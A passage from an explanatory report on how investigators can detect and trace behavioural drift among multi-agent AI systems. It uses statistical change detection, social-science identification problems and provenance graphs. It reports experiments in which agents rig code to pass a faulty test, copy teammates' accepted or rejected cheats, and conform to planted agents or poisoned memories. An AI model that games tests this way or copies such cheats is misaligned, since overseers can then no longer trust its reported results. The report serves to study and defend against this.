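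Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a narrower measure that code can compute. They instructed agents to trade stocks for maximum profit while messages urged them to favor low emissions. The drift score at each step was

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget,

which is 0 when the agent follows its goal fully and 1 when it has abandoned it. The score depends on current holdings, so it can return to zero and show when a drift ended as well as when it began. In ten runs per experiment, newer models stayed near zero on their own, but several drifted after taking over from an older model that had already done so. A clean baseline is therefore no guarantee of how an agent will behave once it has another agent's history in its context.

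### Finding the onset

In the invented company, each agent judges 40 applications with employment gaps a day and normally rejects 4. To find out when that changed, the investigator can use the *cumulative sum*, a method that factories have long used to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Let x_t be the number of rejections on day t. Starting from S_0 = 0, compute

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

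and raise an alarm when S_t reaches h. The allowance k usually lies halfway between the normal count and the count worth detecting. Here k is 7, halfway between 4 and 10, and h is 5. On a normal day x_t is below k, so the sum stays at zero. Several moderately high days can add up to an alarm even if none is striking alone.

The table gives each day's rejections, with the sum in parentheses.

| Agent | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | First alarm |
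|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 15 (8) | Day 4 |
| B | 4 (0) | 12 (5) | 13 (11) | 14 (18) | Day 2 |
| C | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 14 (7) | 16 (16) | Day 3 |
| D | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 13 (6) | Day 4 |

B's 12 rejections on day 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. If each application independently has a 10% chance of rejection, the probability of 12 or more in a day is about 0.0004. But four agents over four days gave 16 opportunities for such a count. Multiplying the probability by 16 (the Bonferroni correction) gives about 0.006, which is still small. Among 1,000 unchanged agents over 30 days, about 11 such counts would turn up by chance.

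The calculation depends on an accurate baseline. If the 10% figure comes from 400 applications over ten earlier days, the true rate could plausibly be 13%. The chance of 12 or more would then be about 0.004, ten times as high, and 0.06 after the correction. Decisions also may not be independent, since an agent that handles a batch in one context may reject several applicants for the same reason. If the earlier daily counts vary more than the 10% model predicts, the investigator should use those counts to set h instead.

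### False alarms, delay and the order of the agents

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. With k = 7, an unchanged agent would set off a false alarm about once in 24 days if h = 1 and about once in 1,700 days if h = 5. With h = 10, B's alarm would come on day 3 and C's on day 4, and A and D would not yet have set one off. The documentation of SAS, a statistical software company, lists three main ways to design such a scheme, one of which is to choose h and k so that the average time before an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short after a shift.

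Repeating an ordinary significance test as data arrive is much worse. Li found that doing this at the 5% level produced false alarms in 75% of streams with no change. A method closely related to the cumulative sum kept false alarms to 8% on the same data, but it detected the switch between Gemini models in only 8% of streams. At any given false-alarm rate, there is a minimum detection delay that no detector can beat (*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, 2026).

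Small changes take longer to detect, which can make two agents appear to have changed in the wrong order. Suppose agent E goes from 4 to 8 rejections a day on day 2, and agent F goes from 4 to 14 on day 5. E's sum grows by 1 a day and reaches 5 on day 6. F's sum jumps to 7 on day 5, so F sets off its alarm first even though E changed three days earlier.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) puts the average delay at no more than h / (Δ − δ), where Δ is the size of the change and δ is the gap between the normal count and k. This limit is 5 / (4 − 3), or five days, for E and less than one day for F. Alqithami also tested a version of the method on simulated learning agents, not language models. The planted misbehavior always began at step 200, and the median delay was 71 steps, but the middle half of the delays ranged from 39 to 177. Because delays vary this much, the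 order of two alarms is weak evidence of which change came first.

A better estimate of the onset is the day after the sum was last at zero. This gives day 2 for E and day 5 for F, which is the right order. With the whole log, the investigator can also compare possible starting days directly. A's counts are about 28 times as likely if its rate jumped on day 4 as if it jumped on day 3. The fifth rejection on day 3 is therefore probably chance, since an unchanged agent rejects five or more on 37% of days.

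The estimated onsets are day 2 for B, day 3 for C and day 4 for A and D. Daily counts can't show whether A or D changed first, though the times of individual decisions might. B was the first to show the behavior, but this doesn't establish that the drift started with B, because the others may have read nothing that came from B, and something else may have changed all four.

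## Telling spread between agents from a shared cause

The screening agents could have changed in the order they did (B first, then C, then A and D) without any contact between them. Suppose the company added a sentence asking for "steady" candidates to all four system prompts on the evening of day 1, and each agent picked up the new prompt only at its next restart. If B restarted first, C a day later, and A and D last, the restarts alone would produce that order.

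Agents in one system usually share a model, much of their prompt, their tools and often a task. A change in any of these can change every agent's behavior. The effects of an impossible task are especially easy to mistake for spread, because agents may start cheating at different times, as each runs out of legitimate approaches.

### The reflection problem

Social scientists face the same difficulty when people in a group behave alike. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) calls it the reflection problem, which arises when a researcher sees how the members of a group behave and wants to know whether the group's average behavior influences each member. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether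 the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both.

Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, separates three explanations, with achievement at school as the example:

- **Endogenous interactions:** a student does better because the other students do better.
- **Contextual interactions:** a student does better because of the other students' characteristics, such as their families' social position.
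- **Correlated effects:** students do similarly because they have the same teachers or similar backgrounds.

Among agents, spread is an endogenous interaction, and a shared cause produces correlated effects. A little algebra shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose an agent's cheating rate is c + βb, where c is the rate that the common prompt would produce by itself, b is the group's average rate and β is the strength of the group's influence. Averaging over the group gives b = c + βb, so

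b = c / (1 − β).

An average rate of 40% fits both c = 40% with β = 0, which means no influence, and c = 10% with β = 0.75. Watching more agents with the same prompt doesn't help, because they all have the same c. Manski (1991) proved a general version of this in the working paper that preceded the 1993 article.

Knowing who changed first is not enough to tell spread from a shared cause. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Cam and Sam, who move to a neighborhood where fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam starts eating there at once and gains weight. Sam takes the bus to a distant grocery store for several months, then gives up and gains weight too. Someone who saw only the two dates might conclude that Sam had copied Cam, when the change in the neighborhood had affected both.

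People also tend to form ties with others like them, which researchers call *homophily*. In Ogburn's example, Pat and Lee become friends because injuries have forced both to stop running, and then both gain weight, Pat sooner than Lee. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observation alone can't separate homophily from influence when the similarity is hidden, unless the researcher makes strong assumptions. Pat's weight gain is a clue to Pat's hidden trait, the friendship makes it likely that Lee shares the trait, and the trait affects Lee's later weight. Pat's weight gain therefore predicts Lee's even if Pat has no effect on Lee.

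One popular way to tell influence from a shared cause is to compare the two directions of a one-sided friendship. If Lee names Pat as a friend but Pat doesn't name Lee, influence should run mainly from Pat to Lee. But when Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another, the expected difference between the directions still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs. Similarly, if a log shows that agent C reads agent B's notes but B never reads C's, B's past behavior may predict C's without having caused it when the system sends both agents the same kind of work.

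### What experiments on agents make possible

Shalizi and Thomas illustrate the problem with two friends, Joey and Ian, who might both jump off a bridge. Researchers usually can't push Joey to see whether Ian jumps, let alone repeat the trial. Someone investigating agents can come close to this by starting many fresh copies of C, giving half of them B's notes, and counting the rejections in each half.

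Such an experiment avoids much of the trouble with hidden traits and chosen contacts. Copies of an agent with the same model, settings and context differ only through the randomness of their output. The investigator can also randomly choose which copies read the notes, so similarity no longer determines who reads what.

The original model may no longer be available for testing, as happened after the Hugging Face attack. Manski warns that people in experiments interact in artificial groups and may behave differently elsewhere, and a test set-up for agents can be just as artificial. Copies of one model also share all of its inclinations, so a shared cause is a more serious alternative to spread for agents than for most groups of people.

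### A cheat that began with an instruction

Both explanations applied in Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments on cheating. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted code. Each problem had one faulty test that every correct solution failed, so an agent had to submit failing code, report the fault or break the rules by rigging its code to pass. A program flagged suspected cheats. Language models then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others, without knowing which condition the agent had been in. In most team experiments, a shared file showed teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

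Vaid blamed the first-round cheating in teams on the sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But the comparison behind that finding changed two things at once, since the agents with the sentence worked alone and those without it worked in teams. Figures from the first two experiments fill the gap:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
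| In a team, with nothing to copy | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

The sentence raised cheating among agents working alone and in teams, while teamwork without it did not. The cells come from three experiments that didn't all use the same problems, so the difference between 44% and 33% may mean little. Team size doesn't explain the cheating either. In a later experiment with empty records, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did.

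The behavior in those first rounds therefore came from an instruction, and no agent had passed it to another. The instruction only described how the system labelled code and didn't recommend cheating, so someone searching the prompts for encouragement to break the rules could have missed it.

It would also have been easy to find an early cheater to blame. If each agent has a 33% chance of cheating in the first round, independently of the others, about 80% of teams of 4 and nearly all teams of 16 will have at least one agent that cheats in that round. Later cheating would then seem to have spread from an early cheater.

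### How much exposure added

Cheating also spread once agents had a cheat to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That gap probably overstates the effect of copying, because agents in live teams aren't randomly assigned to see a cheat. If a problem is easy to rig, the agents working on it are more likely both to see a cheat and to write one.

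Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the record and changing one feature of it at a time. In one, 44% of agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. Exposure still had a large effect, but it added 52 percentage points instead of 90, and the rest of the cheating would have happened without it.

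Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to get both permission and a working method from an accepted cheat, and still get the method from a rejected one. A search for carriers should therefore include rejected work.

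The acceptance sentence still affected whether agents cheated after they had seen a cheat. With an accepted cheat in the record, 81 of 84 agents cheated. Removing the sentence lowered this to 68, and removing the labels but keeping the sentence lowered it to 74. The shared instruction and the teammate's code both contributed, so an investigator who proved that one contributed would not have ruled out the other.

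Models differed widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, while the rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose less, to 58% from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

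### Spread through networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Among the others, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

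This pattern is strong evidence of spread, because a cause common to the whole network should also have affected the agents without cheating neighbors. But the agents may have passed on a way around one faulty test more than a lasting habit, since all 3,055 of them followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

A few agents cheated before any of their neighbors had. Vaid tested one possible reason by showing agents the work of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none of those given an empty record. The teammates had influenced them without cheating, perhaps because the agents inferred from six failures that honest code couldn't pass. A search of what such an agent had read would find no earlier cheat.

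### When a whole group tips

A bias too small to notice in one agent can decide what a group does. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied agents that repeatedly see one another's answers and then answer again. Let m be the balance between two options, from −1 when all agents choose the first to 1 when all choose the second. A simplified form of Okawa's equation for the next round is

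m(t+1) = tanh[K × m(t) + B],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. B is the bias that all the agents share, scaled by the randomness of their answers. K is the pull of the group. It equals λz/T, where λ is an agent's tendency to conform, z is the number of other agents it sees and T is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

Take B = 0.05. An agent working alone, with K = 0, chooses the favored option 52.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, a large group settles at the following shares:

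| Pull of the group (K) | Share choosing the favored option |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 98% |

The bias is the same in every row. Around K = 1, the agents' small individual biases start to reinforce each other, and the group moves almost entirely to one side. Some agent will switch first, but removing it would change little, because the others have the same bias.

Okawa found a similar pattern when agents recommended investments. At low temperatures, their portfolios became concentrated in US stocks within one or two rounds, while at higher temperatures the debate was less sensitive to the initial bias. In small groups the rise was gradual, without a sharp threshold, as the theory predicts. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents also weakened the consensus. The theory fit some models better than others, and the GPT models' estimated tendency to conform was negative in a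 task about gender bias.

An operator could therefore set off a drift by lowering the temperature, adding agents or letting each agent see more of the others' answers. These changes don't appear in the agents' messages, so the investigator needs the history of the system's settings.

Tests on single agents can miss such a bias. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that met in pairs, remembered their recent encounters, and scored points for choosing the same word. The agents' choice probabilities came from four language models. Some groups reliably settled on one word even though a lone agent had no preference. When the words were "straight" and "gay", a lone Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

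Group size also affects whether it makes sense to look for a first mover. Flint and colleagues found that in small groups, early chance choices could lead everyone to agree on either of two words. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was as low as 2 agents for one combination of model and words and around 10,000 for another. If reruns of a system reach different outcomes depending on who speaks first, an early agent may have mattered, but if they all reach the same outcome, the cause is probably something the agents share.

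### What planted agents can do

A few agents with fixed opinions can also shift the opinion of a group. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 discuss four political topics for ten rounds. Between 0 and 10 of them held a planted extreme opinion and never changed it. The others started near the middle of a scale from −2 to 2 and could move one point per round. The table shows how far they moved on average toward the planted opinion.

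| Topic | No planted agents | 2 planted | 10 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Immigration | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Climate change | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |

On three topics, the agents drifted considerably even without planted stubborn agents, which Berjawi and colleagues attribute to a bias in the model. In the immigration discussion, groups with two stubborn agents shifted 1.15 points, and groups with none shifted about two thirds as far, so an investigator who blamed the two agents for the whole shift would overstate their effect. On AI safety regulation, groups without stubborn agents barely drifted, so the evidence that such agents caused a shift would be much stronger.

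All the planted agents argued for the side the others already drifted toward, so the experiment can't show how hard it is to push a group the other way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Each agent chose a side after seeing the others' current opinions, with no memory of earlier rounds. The choices closely followed the same S-shaped curve that Okawa uses.

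In one case, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved to the same side from an even split. After the researchers added 35 stubborn agents for the other side, the group switched and did not switch back when the stubborn agents left. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. The 35 stubborn agents in the first case made up about 41% of the 85 agents, although De Marzo and colleagues write that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group.

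Because the switch lasts, an investigator may arrive after the agents that pushed for it have left. The remaining agents may have ordinary prompts and no memory of the departed ones, so only the log can show that those agents were there. The investigator should therefore list every agent that took part during the period, including those that have since left.

The direction of a drift is a clue to its cause. If a group drifts the way it usually does in reruns, the drift doesn't require an agent to have started it, but a group that drifts the other way was more likely pushed or started from an unusual position. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) measures how large a committed minority must be to overturn a consensus, separately for conventions that groups tend to favor and for those they don't.

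### Four tests

**Comparing exposed with unexposed agents.** In an existing log, this comparison has the same problem as Pat and Lee's friendship, because the exposed agents may already have differed from the others. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, argues this about the Hugging Face attack in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In his account, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Those that read it may have been more willing to join an attack than those that never found it.

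Anderson also quotes an agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. This is weak evidence of influence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behavior. The board may have had a separate effect by giving agents methods they lacked.

A fairer comparison is between agents that were equally stuck on similar tasks and differed only in whether they could reach the board. Shalizi and Thomas describe another check, which is to measure the apparent influence of someone who couldn't have had any. The screening company could use an agent with the same model, prompt and workload in a sealed-off system. If C's changes follow that agent's as closely as they follow B's, the timing isn't evidence that B influenced C.

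Randomly assigning which agents see the original material is better still. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An investigator who tests with made-up material could wrongly conclude that the behavior doesn't spread.

One test is to **run an agent alone**, with nothing from the others in its context. If it still shows the new behavior, something in its own set-up is enough to produce it. If it doesn't, a shared cause is still possible, because the biases that Okawa and Flint and colleagues studied became visible only in groups. The next step is to run a new group without the suspected agent.

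**Remove the suspected sentence.** This should be done both with and without exposure, since the two causes may work together. In the invented company, the investigator might give fresh copies of C 400 applications under each of four conditions and find these rejection rates:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without B's notes | 10% | 25% |
| With B's notes | 12% | 35% |

The new sentence alone raises the rate by 15 points. B's notes add only 2 points under the old prompt, which could be chance, but 10 under the new one. So the prompt is the main cause, and B's notes strengthened its effect. Testing the notes only under the new prompt would have made B look like the origin.

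Replacing every agent's model is the least informative test, because a more resistant model could stop both spread between agents and the effect of a bad shared instruction. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat shows that the outcome depended on the model, but it doesn't show how the behavior reached the other models. Replacing only the suspected origin with a model that doesn't show the behavior is more useful. If the rest of the group still drifts, that agent wasn't necessary for the drift.

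All four tests need more runs than the number of agents suggests, because agents that read one another's work don't provide independent evidence. Ogburn gives a formula for the effective sample size. When every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ, it becomes

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For a team of 16 with a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.9, so the whole team provides about as much evidence as two independent agents. Twenty small teams therefore usually provide better evidence than one large team.

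## Following the behavior back through what each agent read

To find out whether B's change led to the later ones in C, A and D, the investigator needs to know what each agent had read before it changed, and who had written it. Suppose that the four prompts never changed after all, and that the company's log contains these entries about employment gaps:

| Day | Agent | Read | Wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
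| 1 | A | web page p | note n7 |
| 2 | B | n7 | rationale r3 |
| 3 | C | r3 | |
| 4 | D | n7 and r3 | |
| 4 | A | r3 | |

On day 1, after finishing its applications, A looked up interview questions and read a claim on page p that applicants with long career breaks tend to resign early. A saved note n7 to the shared memory: "Treat gaps of six months or more as a retention risk." B read the note the next morning and began to reject more applicants with such gaps. It stored one of its explanations, r3, as an example for the other agents: "Rejected: the pause in employment suggests this person won't stay." The software clears every agent's context overnight, and A didn't open its note again.

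### Building the graph

A *provenance graph* links each output to the agent that produced it and the items that agent had read. Its nodes are agents, model calls and items. In each model call, an agent's model receives a context and produces an output. Items are messages, notes, files, web pages and tool results. A "wrote" edge runs from a call to each item it produced, and a "read" edge runs from an item to each call whose context included it. Another edge links each call to its agent.

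Each call needs its own node because agents read one another's work. In a graph with one node per agent, A leads to B through n7 and B leads back to A through r3, so the graph doesn't show which came first. Giving A's calls on day 1 and day 4 separate nodes removes this loop. Each version of an item also needs its own node. If A had rewritten n7 on day 3, B and D would have read different texts under the same name.

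A read edge should stand for text that reached the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the software around an agent cuts a tool result to fit a budget before the model reads it. If the software keeps only the beginning, the model doesn't receive facts that appear later in the text. If n7 had been a long note with the sentence about gaps at the end, the log might show that B's memory tool returned n7 even though B's model never received that sentence.

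The edges also settle the order of events when the clocks on different machines disagree. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called *happened-before*, which doesn't depend on clocks. Adapted to agents, event *a* happened before event *b* if at least one of these holds:

- The same agent did *a* earlier than *b*.
- *a* is the writing of an item and *b* is a reading of that item.
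- *a* happened before some event *c*, and *c* happened before *b*.

If B's clock runs a day slow, the timestamps may put B's reading of n7 before A's writing of it. The second rule restores the right order. One can also number the events so that each gets a higher number than every event before it. A's reading of p gets 1, its writing of n7 gets 2, B's reading of n7 gets 3 and its writing of r3 gets 4. The readings of r3 by C, D and A all get 5, because the relation doesn't order them. None of those three readings could have influenced another through a recorded item, so the tie between A and D in the daily counts doesn't affect the search.

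### Searching backward

With the graph in place, the investigator can work back from an affected output:

1. Start a list with one affected output, such as C's rejections on day 3.
2. Take an output off the list, find the model call that produced it, and note everything in that call's context.
3. Drop the items that could not have carried the behavior.
4. Find out where each remaining item came from. If an agent in the system wrote it, add it to the list, unless the search has already examined it. If it came from outside, record it as a possible origin.
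5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty.

C had r3 in its context. B wrote r3 with n7 in its context, and A wrote n7 with page p in its context. Page p came from outside the system, so the search stops there. Starting from A's own rejections on day 4 gives the same path, which passes through A twice, first as a reader of r3 and then as the writer of n7.

The search therefore continues from B, the first agent to show the behavior, to A, one of the last. A had passed the behavior on three days before showing it. An investigator who ranked the agents by onset would have ruled out A early and never looked at what it had read on day 1. Page p is now the leading candidate for the origin, although only a replay can show that it had any effect.

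King and Chen (2003), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, developed this kind of search for computer break-ins. Their program, BackTracker, starts from a sign of the intrusion, such as an altered file, and reads the system's log backward. It keeps a time threshold for every program and file it has added to the graph, and ignores events too late to have affected them. If a program wrote the altered file at time 6, only what it read before then is relevant. The same rule helps with agent logs that record when an agent opened an item but don't preserve the context of each call, because anything B opened after writing r3 can't have shaped r3.

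Running the search from several outputs and keeping only the items they share narrows the candidates further. The searches from C, D and A all include r3, n7 and p. The search from B's rejections on day 2 includes n7 and p but not r3, since B wrote r3. So n7 and p are the only items here that could have caused all four changes. But anything all the agents read from the start, such as their common instructions, also appears in every search, so this test can't distinguish an origin from a shared cause.

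### Dependency explosion

The example is easy because its table leaves out everything unrelated to gaps. In a real log, each call's context might also include the agent's instructions, dozens of applications, messages from other agents and pages of earlier conversation. Any of it could have influenced the output. A search that follows every item soon reaches almost every item and agent in the system, a problem security researchers call *dependency explosion*.

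*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) has a small example of how this happens. In a chat of eight messages where the model always receives the full history, the user's first message is in the context of all four replies. More generally, the model's *i*-th reply depends on 2*i* − 1 earlier messages. For *n* replies the number of read edges is

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²,

so a conversation with 100 replies has 10,000 of them. Shared memory has the same effect across agents. If every agent loads the whole memory at each call, then a search from any output reaches every earlier entry, and every agent that wrote one becomes a suspect.

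In the 2005 journal version of the BackTracker paper, King and Chen describe an attack on a machine they had set up as bait. The log for that day contained 1,204,166 events. BackTracker's backward search cut these to 9,825, still far too many for a person to check. Simple filtering rules then reduced them to 28 events, involving 24 programs, files and network connections.

Much of the clutter came from files that many programs share. A command shell reads a history of past commands when it starts and adds to it when it exits, so every session depends on all the earlier ones. A scratchpad that every agent reads and extends would link the agents in the same way. King and Chen accept that such dependencies are real but suggest leaving them out at first and adding them back if the search finds nothing.

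Their most effective rule hid files that nobody had changed during the period, which cut the graph for the same attack from 5,281 objects to 575. The rule works well for tracing drift because an instruction that has stayed the same since before the baseline can't by itself explain a change. It can still contribute to one, as the acceptance sentence did in Vaid's teams, so an investigator should hide unchanged items from the search but keep them in any later replay.

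Another of King and Chen's rules is to ignore what they call low-control events, such as a program seeing a file's name in a list, because these give an attacker too little control to carry out a particular task. This rule is riskier for agents, which can drift without anyone controlling them. The notes about users' traits that Dabas and colleagues tested made agents' tool settings worse without mentioning the settings. Seeing only the note title "Gaps and retention risk" in a list might have been enough to change some of B's decisions.

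This problem is still difficult in intrusion tracing. *Minos* (2026) uses a team of language-model agents to judge individual events during the backward search and tests them on 14 attack scenarios.

### Deciding which links to keep

Step 3 of the search tells the investigator to drop items that could not have carried the behavior, which requires some way of telling which items those are. Several methods exist, and they respond differently when an agent puts what it has read into its own words:

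| Method | Links it keeps | What happens after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Exact copies of an item | The link disappears |
| Text reuse | Outputs that repeat a name, number or phrase | The link disappears if no wording survives |
| Taint label | Everything produced with a labelled item in context | The link survives, along with many irrelevant ones |
| Similarity of meaning | Texts on similar subjects | The link usually survives, but unrelated texts on the same subject match too |
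| Model judgment | Outputs that a model predicts would change without the item | The link can survive, but it rests on a prediction |

A *content hash* is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing a single character produces a different code, so matching hashes can prove that B read n7 exactly as A wrote it. Hashes can't connect n7 to r3, because r3 is a different text.

*ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) traces the reuse of smaller pieces of text. It looks for values from tool results, such as an email address or customer number, that reappear exactly in later outputs. It links each reuse to the first result that contained the value, and if *n* results contain it, a match counts for only 1/*n*. This weighting is sensible because a phrase that appears everywhere is poor evidence of copying. Linking to the first appearance helps to find an origin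 but skips the agents in between. The system is designed to choose what an agent should keep in its context, and the paper measures how well the agent then performs, so the results don't show how often the links are correct.

In the screening company, searching for reused text finds nothing, because "Treat gaps of six months or more as a retention risk" and "the pause in employment suggests this person won't stay" share no words. Comparing their meanings would probably connect them. But all four agents write about employment gaps every day, so many explanations that n7 didn't influence would also look similar to it.

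*Taint labels* come from software security. The operator labels everything from a chosen source, and the label passes to whatever the system produces from it. A label on p would pass to n7 and r3 however much the wording changed. But if everything produced with r3 in context gets the label, so do C's decisions about applicants with no gap, and the explosion returns.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a program called NeuroTaint. It first inserts a random code into what an agent reads and later looks for the code in the agent's actions. If that fails, it looks for shared wording and then for similar meaning, comparing the actions with the whole source and then with short passages of it. If there is still no match, it gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would have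 acted the same way. It also stores its labels with the agent's saved memories, so it can trace a report on day 4 back to a document the agent saved on day 1.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from an untrusted source was meant to reach or influence a sensitive action. The program found:

- all 60 cases in which the code or some of the wording survived;
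- all 15 in which it had to match one passage of a long document;
- 75 of the 85 that it could recognize only by their general meaning;
- 37 of the 40 in which the source changed what the agent did but left no trace in the text.

It raised 16 false alarms, mostly where an output happened to be about the same subject as the source or repeated information the model already had. Most of the 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed recall from memory.

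These figures probably make tracing look easier than it is. The same team wrote the program and the scenarios, and the scenarios include types of case that match the program's methods. A drift can also pass through several paraphrases, and the program can miss the link at any of them. If it has a 75/85 (about 88%) chance of finding each link, independently of the others, it finds all three links from p to C's decisions only 69% of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a context contains 200 items and only one carried the behavior, a false alarm rate of 16 in 200, or 8%, would produce about 16 false links alongside the true one.

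FIDES, a system that relies mainly on labels and known paths between tools, did much worse on the same scenarios, with 106 false alarms and 92 misses. This is a somewhat unfair test of labelling because FIDES is designed to block risky actions as they happen. Also, 40 of its misses come from four frameworks on which it flagged nothing, which looks more like a failure to connect with those frameworks than a weakness of labelling.

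The prediction method can also miss a cause because it removes only one source at a time. D read both n7 and r3, and either might have been enough to change it. If so, removing one would still leave the other to change D, and each would look harmless although together they caused the change. An investigator should also remove both at once.

Smaller items make all of these methods more precise. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) splits messages into single claims and keeps a graph of which claim depends on which. If n7 had also contained advice on formatting, such a graph could show that C's decisions depended only on the claim about gaps. Paraphrase is still difficult to handle, because someone has to decide whether a new sentence restates an old claim.

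Requiring evidence at each step back also limits the search. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instructs a language model to move blame from one step to an earlier one only if the original log shows the earlier step's expected effect in the later step. In the example, the search could move from r3 to n7 because r3 treats a gap as a sign that someone will leave, which is the expected effect of n7.

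### Graph systems built for agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a standard for recording where data came from, to cover AI agents. Its software wraps each call to a language model and saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. It links these to the tool that made the call and to the ordinary computing tasks around it. To find where faulty data originated, a user can trace a bad decision back through the model's response and the tool's inputs to the original sensor readings. They can also trace it forward to the results it affected.

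The paper demonstrates its method on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer. After each printed layer, an agent chooses the settings for the next one, based partly on its earlier decisions. The paper shows that people can use the records to answer such questions, but it doesn't measure how often the answers identify the true source of an error. The printer example also illustrates dependency explosion, because a print can have thousands of layers, and the full history of the decision for layer 1,000 includes the 999 decisions before it.

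*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared-memory system that comes closer to what the screening company needs. The system records which agents wrote and read each memory, and which memories went into each summary. When an agent writes a new entry, the entry inherits the identifiers of the memories the agent had retrieved. If one agent summarizes a poisoned document and another summarizes that summary, the second summary can still be traced to the document, even if it repeats none of the document's words.

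These inherited links show what an agent retrieved, not what it used, so they don't solve the explosion. The system limits it, though, by returning at most five memories per query. In 2,700 invented tasks, it succeeded 95% of the time and chose exactly the right response, such as allowing or blocking an action, 73% of the time. Those scores measure decisions about risky actions, not how well the system finds an origin. The software also clears the graph after every task, so the tests don't cover a drift that builds up over several days.

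Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, tested whether a backward search finds the step that caused an error. The program connects each action to the same agent's previous action, the messages it received and the data it used. It searches back from the error and ranks the steps it finds by features such as position in the run and number of connections. On 550 artificial failures, it ranked the correct step first 95% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4 reading the whole log.

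However, the runs were short, averaging 10.8 steps, and each contained one planted error. Wang planted 60% of the errors in the second or third step, and a version of the program that used only the position of each step still got 87% right. The program may therefore have learned mostly where Wang tended to put the errors. In a long-running system, nobody knows where in the log a drift is likely to begin. *GraphTracer* (2025) also searches back through a graph of information passed between agents, but builds the graph while the agents are running.

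*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and finds no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to result. It also distinguishes between a source that *supports* a decision, by giving a good reason for it, and one that *influences* the decision, by helping to bring it about. A false memory can influence an action without supporting it. Tracing a drift requires finding the sources that influenced it. A tool that finds the best supporting source for r3 might instead return a respectable study of staff turnover that B never opened.

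### When there are no read records

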